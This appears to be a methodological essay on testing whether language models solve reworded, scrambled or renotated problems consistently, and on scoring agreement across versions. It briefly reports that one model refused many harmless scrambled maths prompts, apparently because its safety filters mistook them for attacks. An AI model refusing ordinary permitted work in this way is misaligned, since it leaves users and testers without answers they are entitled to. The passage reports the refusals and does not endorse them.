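Some tests keep a problem's wording but make the text hard to read. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used 13 methods to scramble problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary school students. The methods included reversing the order of the words, spelling each word backwards, mixing two problems together letter by letter, and writing the text in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to recover the original text for every method except one, which needed no decoding.

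Here is a short instruction written in two zigzags, with underscores for spaces:

```
Horizontal     Vertical

ADD_           A_TX
OT_2           D2OI
_SIX           D__S
```

Both grids contain "ADD 2 TO SIX". In the first, the reader goes left to right along the top row, right to left along the second, and left to right along the third. In the second, the reader goes down the first column, up the next, and so on.

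Across all 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the strange text as an attack. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the maths, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

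The two zigzags show how much of the loss can come from reading alone. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% right with the horizontal zigzag and 65% with the vertical one. Qwen3-30B, an open model, got 16% and about 1%. The mathematics was identical and both grids contained the complete text, so the difference must come from extracting the text from the grid.

Scrambling of this kind preserves the structure of the problem exactly but adds a deciphering task. A tester could ask the model to write out the recovered problem, then judge its mathematical competence only on the cases where it did so correctly. Changing the vocabulary, by giving familiar terms new meanings in the prompt, affected all the models much less.

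### Logically equivalent sentences

Rewriting a problem with different sentences is riskier, because the new sentences may not mean the same as the old ones. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) devised Logifus, a method for making such rewrites, and used it to build LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 questions in four areas. The table gives the percentage that GPT-5 got right without worked examples.

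| Area | Typical change | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Extra negations in the premises | 98 | 56 |
| Family relations | A longer description of a relative | 52 | 46 or 45, depending on length |
| Number series | Planet names or codes instead of digits | 77 | 60 |
| Directions | Detours that cancel out | 64 | 44 |

Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both forms. Borah and colleagues conclude that current models parse questions without deep understanding.

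However, several of the rewrites change the problem itself. For example, one original premise is that humans are mammals. Its replacement is the negation of "if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal." The negation of "if p, then q" is "p and not q", so the new premise means that every human is a mammal and also that something is not an animal, which the original premise didn't claim.

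Another rewrite replaces "A is the brother of B" with a sentence in which A is the husband of B's sister-in-law. But B's sister-in-law could be the sister of B's wife, and then her husband need not be B's brother.

The paper prints four of GPT-5's wrong answers along with the model's explanations, and only one is clearly the model's fault.

- In a problem about video games, every game that sells more than a million copies makes a top 10 list. The rewrite makes a million sales *necessary* for being on the list, which reverses the rule. GPT-5 objected that a million sales would therefore not be enough to put a game on the list. The researchers call this a mistake about the direction of the implication, but the model had read the new sentence correctly.
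- In a family puzzle, V points to a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather. The official answer is that the boy is V's brother. The rewrite replaces "my grandfather" with "my great-grandfather's only grandson", who is V's father. The boy is now the son of the only son of V's father. If V is male, that makes him V's son, as GPT-5 answered. If V is female, he is her nephew. He isn't V's brother in either case.
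- Two people originally set off in opposite directions, turn after every kilometre, and meet after 3 km. The rewritten story, as printed, doesn't mention that they start in opposite directions. GPT-5 assumed that both faced north and answered 4 km, which is correct on that assumption.
- In a number series, GPT-5 decoded the disguised digits and worked out that the missing term was 31. It then continued the series past its end and gave 141 as its answer.

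Four examples are too few to estimate what share of the questions are faulty. But these four passed a check by two people, who agreed closely with each other. A theorem prover had also checked the logic problems, but a prover can check only formulas, not English sentences. The drop from 98% to 56% on logic is therefore not a reliable measure of how much wording affects GPT-5.

The detours in the direction problems raise a different difficulty because they add work without changing the procedure, as the larger map does in the courier's problem. A walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. Both walks end in the same place, but the second has six stages instead of two, so the solver has more positions to calculate.

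A safer way to reword logic problems is to make the changes in formal logic first. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) applied rules of equivalence to formal premises, then translated the results back into English using the same procedure as for the originals. Even advanced models lost accuracy and became less consistent, so faulty rewriting can't be the whole explanation.

Negation seems to cause much of the inconsistency in models' answers to reworded questions. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, using double negatives, the passive voice and other changes. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but scored 60.3% for consistency. Gu and Chen found that the inconsistency came mainly from rewrites with many negations rather than from simple rephrasing.

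Their example asks whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true that cats are mammals. The logical answer is yes, but in everyday English a plain "yes" or "no" to a negative question can be ambiguous. To separate real contradictions from unclear replies, a tester could ask the model to end by stating whether cats are mammals.

Even a few faulty rewrites can change how models rank. *FormInv* (2026) audited a published set of reworded maths problems and found wrong paraphrases in 4 of its 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The audit found the errors with little effort by looking for items where most models agreed. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key or the rewrite may be wrong.

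The largest of these tests, *InvariantBench* by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, used 1,200 problems with four equivalent forms of each. Strong models lost 1% to 5% of their accuracy when the form changed, and smaller ones lost more than 10 percentage points. Yet most of the 15 models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems, compared with over 48% for the best models and over 98% for people.

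Rewording can't account for all of this gap. If a model gets 90% right on each of four forms, its errors can affect at most 40% of the problems, so it must get all four forms right on at least 60%. For that share to be below 5%, its average accuracy must be below about 76%. Most of the models must therefore have made many mistakes regardless of form.

Here is what each kind of change preserves and what it adds:

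| Change | Does the problem stay the same? | What the solver has to do in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling the text | Yes, if the solver can recover it exactly | Decipher it |
| New numbers | No, but the method does | Different arithmetic |
| An irrelevant clause | Yes, if it really is irrelevant | Decide whether to ignore it |
| Double negatives | Yes, if the writer is careful | Work out what the sentence asserts |
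| Indirect family relations | Only if the description still fits just one relationship | Infer the relationship |
| Detours that cancel out | No, but the final position does | Keep track of more moves |

### Blocksworld as a graph

A change of notation can be more exact, because the tester can match every rule in one form to a rule in the other. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) used Blocksworld, a domain in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They presented each problem both in PDDL and as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows.

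One example has three towers of blocks. In the graph, R stands for the table, and an arrow leads from each block to the one on top of it.

```
b1
b7
b4    b6    b5          R → n2 → n4 → n7 → n1
b2    b3    b8          R → n3 → n6
--------------          R → n8 → n5
     table
```

A separate node, T, stands for the robot's hand. When the robot is holding block b1, an arrow leads from T to n1. A block is clear when its node is a "leaf", meaning that no arrow leads out of the node.

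| Blocksworld action | Graph operation |
|---|---|
| Take a block off another block | Detach a leaf from its parent |
| Put a block on the table | Attach the node at T to R |
| Pick up a block from the table | Detach a leaf from R |
| Put a block on another block | Attach the node at T to a leaf |

Suppose the goal is to have b4 on b6. The shortest solution has six steps in either form:

```
unstack b1 b7       DETACH_NODE(n1, n7)
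put-down b1         ATTACH_TO_ROOT(n1)
unstack b7 b4       DETACH_NODE(n7, n4)
put-down b7         ATTACH_TO_ROOT(n7)
unstack b4 b2       DETACH_NODE(n4, n2)
stack b4 b6         ATTACH_NODE(n4, n6)
```

Both prompts list the facts in scrambled order instead of showing the towers as a picture, so the model has to reconstruct the towers. The graph prompt avoids words such as "block" and "table", which might cue the usual way of solving these puzzles. But it explains the rules in English, whereas the Blocksworld prompt gives them in PDDL, so the prompts differ in more than notation.

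The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 33 problems in which the number of towers, their height and the number of blocks in the goal increased together. Only valid plans counted as successes, and every valid plan in this set was also as short as possible.

| Length of the shortest plan | Problems | Solved as Blocksworld | Solved as a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 422 steps | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| 502 to 1,284 steps | 18 | 1 | 6 |

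In Blocksworld form, Gemini first failed on a problem that required 502 steps and solved none that required more than 536. In graph form, it failed on the smallest problem, which required 22 steps, but solved the largest, which had 98 towers and required at least 1,284 steps.

Blocksworld's advantage on the smaller problems is fairly convincing, because its results were better on all seven problems where the two forms differed. On the larger problems, the graph's results were better on six and Blocksworld's on one. If neither form were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. Dividing the problems at the point where Blocksworld first failed also exaggerates the contrast.

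Bohnet and colleagues describe an abrupt change from perfect plans to complete breakdown. But of the 19 graph plans that failed, 12 had exactly as many steps as the shortest solution. In those cases the model may well have found the right approach and then made a slip, such as naming the wrong node. By contrast, 8 of the 17 Blocksworld failures have no plan length in the results, which suggests that the model never produced a plan.

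In another set of problems, a single block lay in one of 12 towers, which were up to almost 1,000 blocks high. Gemini solved 13 of the 48 problems in Blocksworld form and 14 in graph form. In Blocksworld form, it first failed at 301 steps, and its longest successful plan had 619 steps. In graph form, the corresponding figures were 275 and 989.

A third set increased the number of blocks in the goal. According to the paper's text, the graph failures began at around 90 goal blocks, but its results include failures at 29, 34 and 79. It is unclear where the Blocksworld failures began, because the published table covers only 20 of the 43 problems. The table includes all 14 that Gemini solved in Blocksworld form, so the missing ones must all be failures.

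These results are good evidence that Gemini's planning doesn't depend on familiar wording about blocks and tables. They also suggest that the form of a problem affects its performance, since it solved all 15 smaller problems in one form and only about half in the other. Those failures may be due to the unfamiliar notation or to the different way the prompt explained the rules.

### Notation in mathematics

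Mathematicians routinely write the same problem in different notations, and the choice of notation can change how much work the problem takes. Suppose a right-angled triangle has short sides of 6 and 8, and we want the distance from the right angle to the midpoint of the longest side.

- In classical geometry, the longest side is 10, and a theorem says that the distance is half of that, so it is 5.
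- With coordinates, the corners are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8). The midpoint is (3, 4), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 from the right angle.
- With vectors, the short sides are **b** and **c**, where |**b**| = 6, |**c**| = 8 and **b** · **c** = 0. The distance is |**b** + **c**|/2 = √(36 + 64)/2 = 5.

The three versions contain the same information, but a solver who remembers the theorem can apply it immediately to the first, while the other two encourage calculation.

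*Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* compared models' performance on school problems written in these three notations. Models generally did best with classical geometry and worst with vectors. Claude Haiku had the largest reported gap, with 60% right in classical form and 46% in vector form. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, met the test's standard for solving all three versions on only 4.4% of problems.

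Vectors remained harder after the researchers controlled for problem length and symbol complexity. That makes long formulas an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in the number of steps or in how often each notation appeared in the models' training data.

In *GSM-Identity*, Negi, Puccetti and Esuli (2026) rewrote the numbers in school maths problems as less obvious expressions of equal value. For instance, 12 might become √144, which adds a small calculation to the problem. They also tested people and reported that the models were more resilient to these changes, so a drop in a model's score doesn't by itself show that its competence is less general than a person's.

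### Moving a problem to another science

When a problem moves to a new subject, the solver may need different facts. A 2026 dataset uses this to separate reasoning from knowledge, with 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Its developers call two problems isomorphic if they have the same logical structure and solution procedure but require different knowledge.

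Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems. Two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair from 1 to 5, based on whether the two problems required the same reasoning but different knowledge, were equally hard, and each contained all the necessary information. People then audited a sample, and the developers estimate that about 6% of the accepted pairs are invalid. Both judges were also among the models tested, so the selection could have favoured pairs that suited them.

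One of the developers' examples pairs a problem about a pipe with one about a membrane. In the first, water flows through the pipe at 18 metres per second where the diameter is 2 cm, and the question is how fast it flows where the diameter is 3 cm. In the second, a gas passes through a membrane at 0.12 units per square centimetre where the area is 4 cm², and the question is the rate where the area is 6 cm².

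The total flow stays constant in both, so the solver can multiply by a ratio of areas:

```
pipe:      18 × (2/3)²  = 8
membrane:  0.12 × (4/6) = 0.08
```

The two problems aren't quite isomorphs. The membrane problem gives the areas directly, but the pipe problem gives diameters, so the solver has to square their ratio to get the ratio of areas. A solver who uses the membrane method on the pipe problem, without squaring, gets 12, one of the wrong multiple-choice options. It's also unclear whether the problems require different knowledge, since both depend on the same rule about constant flow.

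Another example pair has a more serious fault, which is that one of the official answers is wrong. Both problems ask for the probability that the average of a sample falls within a given range. The first is about oxygen intake, and its official answer of 0.6247 is correct. The second is about the concentration of a salt solution, with a mean of 0.850, a standard deviation of 0.042 and a sample of 36. The standard error is 0.042/√36 = 0.007, so the range from 0.836 to 0.859 extends from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above it. The probability is about 0.878, but the official answer is again 0.6247, so a model that solved both problems correctly would get credit for only one.

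### Testing the main result of the science pairs

The developers made five comparisons between models with and without reasoning. A "gain" is a problem that the reasoning version got right and the standard version got wrong. In two comparisons, they switched reasoning on and off in one model. In the other three, they used two different models, so reasoning wasn't the only thing that changed.

There was a gain on at least one problem of a pair in 69 cases, counting each pair once per comparison. In 63 of these cases (91.3%), the gain was on only one of the two problems. The developers concluded that reasoning helps models retrieve and apply facts but doesn't improve the logical procedure. They argue that a better procedure should have produced gains on both problems.

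We can check this against what would happen by chance. Suppose each problem has probability g of showing a gain, independently of its partner. A pair shows a gain on both problems with probability g², and on exactly one with probability 2g(1 − g). Among the pairs with any gain, the expected one-sided share is:

```
2g(1 − g) / (2g(1 − g) + g²) = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g)
```

If g is 0.05, the share is about 97%. So rare gains will nearly always be one-sided, whatever causes them.

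We can estimate g from the published counts. Each comparison involves 288 problems, and a gain on both members of a pair counts as two gains.

| Comparison | Problems with a gain | Estimate of g | Expected one-sided share | Observed one-sided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 5.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 21 | 7.3% | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 2.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
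| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 22 | 7.6% | 96.0% | 77.8% |
| All five | 75 | 5.2% | 97.3% | 91.3% |

The observed share is lower than the expected share, but it should be higher if the developers' conclusion is right. If gains on the two problems in a pair were independent, about two pairs would have shown gains on both, but six did. The chance of six or more is roughly 3%, although the comparisons used the same problems and so aren't independent of one another. Four of the six came from QwQ-32B. These joint gains might reflect a real improvement in procedure, or they might occur because the two problems in a pair tend to be about equally hard.

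A gain on only one problem also doesn't mean that the model failed the other. The standard version may have already solved it, which would make a gain impossible. This must have been common, since GPT-4o-mini solved 61.5% of the problems. Solving one problem without reasoning and both with it would count as evidence that reasoning doesn't improve procedure.

Many of the gains may have come from answers changing by chance. When Qwen3-32B switched to reasoning, it solved 21 problems it had previously missed and missed 20 it had previously solved. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 8 and 9. Almost a quarter of all responses across the study's tests were also unusable, mostly because the model ran out of tokens.

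The 91.3% therefore can't show whether reasoning improves knowledge or procedure. The counts do show that switching on reasoning made almost no overall difference to these two models on these problems. To learn more, a tester could take the pairs in which the standard version failed both problems and count how often reasoning that fixed one also fixed the other. The same count for unrelated problems of similar difficulty would provide the baseline.

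### How much structure two subjects need to share

One of the developers' five types of structure consists of recalling a formula, substituting the given values and calculating the result. This description alone is too loose to define an isomorph, because it fits most textbook exercises. It covers both finding the current through a resistor, which requires one division, and calculating the growth of a population, which may require an exponential. Knowing how to solve one of these problems isn't enough to solve the other.

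A closer match would keep the equation and change only what its terms stand for. Suppose we want to know how much of an 80-gram radioactive sample remains after 9 days if its half-life is 3 days. Now suppose a patient has 80 milligrams of a drug in the blood, with a half-life of 3 hours, and we want to know how much remains after 9 hours. Both solutions follow the same steps, since three half-lives pass in each case and the amount halves from 80 to 40, then to 20, then to 10.

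The developers' instructions asked for the same mathematical operations but also required a different formula in each partner problem. These requirements conflict unless the two formulas happen to have the same form. To test procedure rather than recall, the tester can print the formula in both versions.

Mathematical problems are easier to move to a new subject because they often need no outside facts. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes changing the subject as one of several ways to alter competition problems. Its example of a large effect came from a different kind of change. GPT-OSS-120B's score on one problem fell from 70% to 20% after experts edited the problem to exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. Such an edit can expose a weakness, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing only the subject.

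The monster versions of the Tower of Hanoi would avoid most of these difficulties, and human solution times are available for comparison. A search in late 2026 found no study that had given these versions to language models. A tester would probably need more than three monsters, since the three-monster puzzle can be solved in five moves. Which version would be harder for models is also unclear. People struggle to imagine a globe changing size, but a model working in text has to write down a new state whether a globe changes size or moves to another monster.

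## Scoring agreement across versions

The tester has to score the two versions of each problem together, because a model can get the same average on both versions even when presentation affects which problems it solves. Suppose a model gets 80% right on each of two valid versions of 1,000 problems. It may have solved the same 800 problems both times, or it may have solved 600 in both versions, 200 only in the first, and another 200 only in the second.

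Jiang and Zhai, who built the ordering task about people in a queue, use R for the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly, D for the share in which it gets both wrong, and U for the share in which it gets exactly one right.

```
R + D + U = 1
mean accuracy = R + U/2
invariance    = R + D
```

A pair in U adds half a point to the mean because one of its two answers is correct. Invariance equals R + D when a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, because two wrong answers must then be the same. If the answers are numbers, a model can wrongly answer 12 to one version and 15 to the other, so invariance may be lower than R + D.

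These three imaginary models all get 80% right on each version:

| Model | R | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 80% of problems in either version | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Has an 80% chance of being right every time it answers | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Fails 20% of problems in one version and a different 20% in the other | 60% | 0% | 40% |

With these averages, R can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. In general, it can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies or be less than their sum minus 100%. Counting how often the answers change gives U but doesn't separate R from D, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to both versions of every problem would look perfectly stable.

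### Disagreement between repeated runs

A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each version correctly gets both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the remaining 32% of pairs it gets exactly one right, even though presentation has no effect on its accuracy. Labeling a pair "presentation-dependent" therefore doesn't establish that presentation caused the difference.

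Real models behave partly like this because they usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. A tester can measure how much disagreement this causes by sending the same version twice in separate sessions. The imaginary model's answers would disagree in 32% of these repeats too, so all of its U would be noise.

It is better to repeat both versions, because a model may solve one more reliably than the other. Let p be its chance of solving a problem in the first version and r its chance in the second.

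```
one right, across versions:           p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)
one right, first version repeated:    2p(1 − p)
one right, second version repeated:   2r(1 − r)
```

Subtracting the average of the two repeat figures from the figure for different versions gives exactly (p − r)². Suppose p is 0.95 and r is 0.70. The model gets exactly one right in 32% of pairs across versions, in 9.5% of repeats of the first version and in 42% of repeats of the second. The two repeat figures average 25.75%, and subtracting that from 32% leaves 6.25%, or 0.25². A tester who repeated only the first version would subtract 9.5% and be left with 22.5%, much of which is chance variation in the answers to the second version.

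Højer proposes comparing the probabilities directly. He calls a model approximately invariant if the probabilities of its possible outputs shift by at most a small amount when a problem changes form but keeps its logic. For an answer scored as right or wrong, the shift is the difference between p and r, which is 25 percentage points in this example. Measuring it for a single problem takes many runs. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of data science tasks, repeats each prompt about 100 times. Even with 100 runs, an estimate of 70% is uncertain by about 9 points in either direction.

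The amount of noise varies greatly between models. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models three times each on the same problems, which involved finding the root cause of a failure. The weaker model's results were inconsistent on 32% to 36% of the cases, depending on the method it used, meaning that it solved them in some runs but not in others. The stronger model's results were inconsistent on only 7% to 8%. With one method, the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical runs. A tester who had used a different version of the problems in each run might have attributed that 14-point range to presentation.

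A tester can reduce the noise, but not eliminate it, by having the model always choose its most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice in this way on 6,596 wordings of 902 school maths problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed between runs, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly repeatable.

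Wording can affect answers even without random sampling. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with deterministic decoding and found substantial inconsistency between wordings with the same meaning. But greedy decoding can make a model seem more certain than it is. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, it will answer yes on every repeat, though almost any change to the prompt could change the answer to no.

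### Queues of up to 1,024 people

Jiang and Zhai call their method competence-based evaluation. It requires a correct answer to every equivalent version of a problem, and applies this same condition to problems of increasing size. This gives a profile of how R, D and U change as the problems grow, instead of a single score.

In the main experiment, from October 2026, queue sizes doubled from 4 to 1,024 people. Each of the nine sizes had 200 pairs of problems, and half the correct answers were yes. The matched version reworded some "in front of" comparisons with "behind" and put the names and sentences in a new order. Six models answered yes or no with little or no reasoning first. A longer queue means more text to handle but not necessarily more inferences, because one sentence about the end of the queue can reveal the answer.

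On problems with four people, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 people, its accuracy was 77.5% on the original questions and 68.5% on the reworded ones. If its successes on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 53% of pairs. It got both right in 56.8%, which is only slightly higher, so solving one version of a long problem was only weak evidence that it would solve the other.

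The table pools all nine sizes, and all figures are percentages. The second-to-last column shows how often the model changed its answer when the version changed, and the last column shows how often it did so when it received the original prompt again.

| Model | Original right | Reworded right | Both right | Changed with version | Changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 14.3 | 6.3 |
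| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 27.9 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 27.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 32.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 35.2 |

Every model changed its answer more often when the version changed than when the original was repeated, so presentation did matter. But a large part of the weaker models' disagreement would have occurred even without a change of version. GPT-5-mini changed its answer in nearly a third of pairs, and about three-quarters of that would have occurred if it had seen the original twice. Once the disagreement between repeats is subtracted, the six models are much more alike, with 6 to 11 points of extra disagreement each. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original version, and they acknowledge that models may have been less certain about the reworded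 one, so the extra disagreement can't be attributed to presentation alone.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while results on many individual problems change, because the gains and losses cancel out. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original version and 72.0% on the reworded one, but it got 278 problems right only in the original and 314 right only in the reworded version.

To find out which part of the rewrite lowered accuracy, Jiang and Zhai tested the changes separately on the two strongest models. Reordering the sentences changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewording every comparison as well lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. All the sentences in that version use "behind", so mixing two phrases can't be the main difficulty.

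A second task used if-then rules about made-up words. One version wrote each rule as "If a and b, then c" and the other as "c holds whenever a and b hold". For each of eight models, average accuracy on the two versions differed by less than two points, yet the model got exactly one version right in 18% to 32% of pairs. Nobody reran the same prompts, so it's unclear how much of this disagreement was noise.

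### Left and right instead of front and behind

The researchers also tested the six models on the same queues, reworded so that people stood to the left or right of one another. The table gives the percentage of the original questions each model got right.

| Model | Front/behind | Left/right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 79.1 |
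| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 64.2 |

GPT-4.1 drops from second place to fourth, and Qwen3.5-27B rises from third to first. A tester who used only one pair of words could therefore misjudge which model was better at ordering things.

Much of GPT-4.1's loss in accuracy came from a bias toward answering yes. It answered yes to 78% of the original left/right questions, although yes was the correct answer to only half of them. Its accuracy rose to 83.8% when some of the sentences said "right" instead of "left", whereas rewording lowered its accuracy with the other vocabulary.

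Jiang and Zhai tried 31 vocabularies, including invented ones. Qwen3.5-27B did well when problems described people as more or less "zorbic" than one another, with 87.1% accuracy. The tested models did badly when people stood "vorpward" or "morpward" of one another, even though the prompt explained that the two words were opposites. Some of the difference is probably because English grammar makes it obvious that "more zorbic" is the opposite of "less zorbic".

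### Correcting for agreement by chance

In an earlier batch of the same kind of problem, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions in 97.8% of pairs with 16 people. But it was right only about half the time, because it said yes to nearly every question, regardless of the queue.

One way to correct for chance agreement is to calculate how often two answers would match if the model ignored the problem and said yes at its usual rate. If q is the share of its answers that are yes, two unrelated answers are both yes with probability q² and both no with probability (1 − q)².

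```
expected agreement = q² + (1 − q)²
κ = (invariance − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

The corrected score, κ (kappa), is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than expected by chance. A model that says yes 90% of the time would agree with itself in 82% of pairs by chance. If its measured invariance is also 82%, κ is 0. For a model that always gives the same answer, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

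With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had almost the same invariance (67.3% and 67.0%), but κ was 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.16 for GPT-5. Given the formula for κ, these values imply that GPT-5 gave its most common answer about 73% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 63%, so more of GPT-5's agreement could have come from repeating that answer regardless of the problem.

κ can't replace R, because it ignores whether the answers are correct. A model that always gave the opposite of the right answer would have a κ of 1.

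### More reasoning

Most of GPT-5.4's improvement with reasoning on the front/behind test came at the lowest of its three reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Original right | Reworded right | Invariance | Reasoning tokens, original | Reasoning tokens, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 | 1,545 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 | 2,718 |
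| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 | 3,455 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to a repeated prompt 90.3% of the time, about 11 points more than when the version changed. At medium effort, its answers matched 98.8% of the time on repeats and 98.4% across versions, so changing the version had almost no effect beyond the variation between repeats. But the reworded problems took over 50% more reasoning at every setting. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on the unfamiliar form by using more reasoning, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on planning tasks with random names.

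The separate batch with 2,048 people illustrates why invariance should be reported with R. We can work out the outcomes from the published accuracies and invariance.

| Effort, 2,048 people | R | D | U | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| High | 63% | 4% | 33% | 67% |

Invariance alone made the model look worse when it reasoned more, because at low effort it often gave the same wrong answer to both versions of a problem. κ at low effort was only 0.05. At high effort, the model solved most of the original problems but often failed the reworded ones.

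Reasoning also complicates scoring, because a model can run out of tokens before it answers. With a budget of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer to both versions in 99.9% of the pairs it finished. Counting unfinished pairs as disagreements lowered the figure to 75.4%. Testers should report both figures, since the first measures only the consistency of finished answers and the second reflects what a user with that budget would get.

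### Whether a difference could be chance

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, compares a model's average accuracy on two versions of the same problems. It uses only the problems the model solved in exactly one version. Let b be the number solved only in the original version and c the number solved only in the other. If neither version were harder on average, each of these problems would be equally likely to count toward b or c.

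```
χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)
```

A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the versions were equally hard. When b + c is 25 or less, Jiang and Zhai instead calculate the exact coin-toss probability.

For GPT-5-mini, b is 278 and c is 314, which gives 35² / 592, or about 2.1. A difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. For GPT-5.4 at high effort with 2,048 people, the published figures imply that b is 62 and c is 4, which gives about 49, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

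Yet U was 33% in both cases. GPT-5-mini's mismatches went in both directions, while nearly all of GPT-5.4's went in one. McNemar's test detects only a difference between the averages, so a result like GPT-5-mini's does not show that a model is stable. Running the test on many models will also produce some low probabilities by chance, so Jiang and Zhai use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

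For quantities such as invariance, a tester can calculate a paired bootstrap interval. A program randomly draws as many pairs from the results as the original test had, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. All the answers to one problem have to stay together in each draw. Otherwise the program would treat easy and hard problems as if they were randomly mixed between the versions, and the interval would usually be too wide. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised GPT-5.4's invariance by 16.8 points, with a paired bootstrap interval from 14.7 to 18.8.

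The interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for the choice of how to reword them, which can matter more. In the results above, the reworded comparisons were grouped together at one end of the queue. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 82.6% of these problems right, 5.5 points better than on the originals. When Jiang and Zhai spread the same number of reworded comparisons along the queue, it got 74.9%, 2.2 points worse than on the originals. A tester with only one of these sets could have concluded that rewording helps the model or that it hurts, depending on which set it was.

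### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose we want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between a model's accuracy on two versions. If we accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the number of pairs is roughly:

```
pairs = 7.85 × U / (difference)²
```

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The difference is 0.05, so its square is 0.0025.

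| Pairs with exactly one right (U) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 630 |
| 32% | about 1,000 |

So a noisy model needs a much larger test than a steady one. The 32% row matches the imaginary model with an 80% chance of success each time. At that accuracy, a test that used different problems for the two versions would also need about 1,000 problems per version. Pairing saves effort only when a model that solves one version is more likely to solve the other.

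Jiang and Zhai estimate that with their 1,800 pairs they could detect a difference in invariance of about 3.7 points between two models or settings. By the same scaling, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 990 pairs, which is close to the last row. Estimates from their 200 pairs at a single size are much less precise, with a margin of about ±5 points at 85% invariance and ±7 points at 50%.

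Thresholds, such as the size at which a model's invariance first drops below 85%, are also unreliable when samples are small. GPT-5's invariance stayed close to 85% over a range of sizes, and the researchers calculated that a fresh set of 200 pairs per size would put the crossing in the same place only half the time.

These calculations assume that the model answers each version once. Measuring the noise by asking each version twice takes four answers per problem instead of two, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more problems and estimating the noise more accurately.

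### Requiring every version to be correct

With more than two versions, a tester can choose to give credit for a problem only if the model solves every version. This all-versions-correct score is the natural extension of R. It is demanding, and adding versions of the same problems can lower it but never raise it.

The table shows what can happen to a model that gets 95% right on every version.

| Versions | Same problems solved every time | Each answer has a separate 95% chance | Failures never overlap |
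|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
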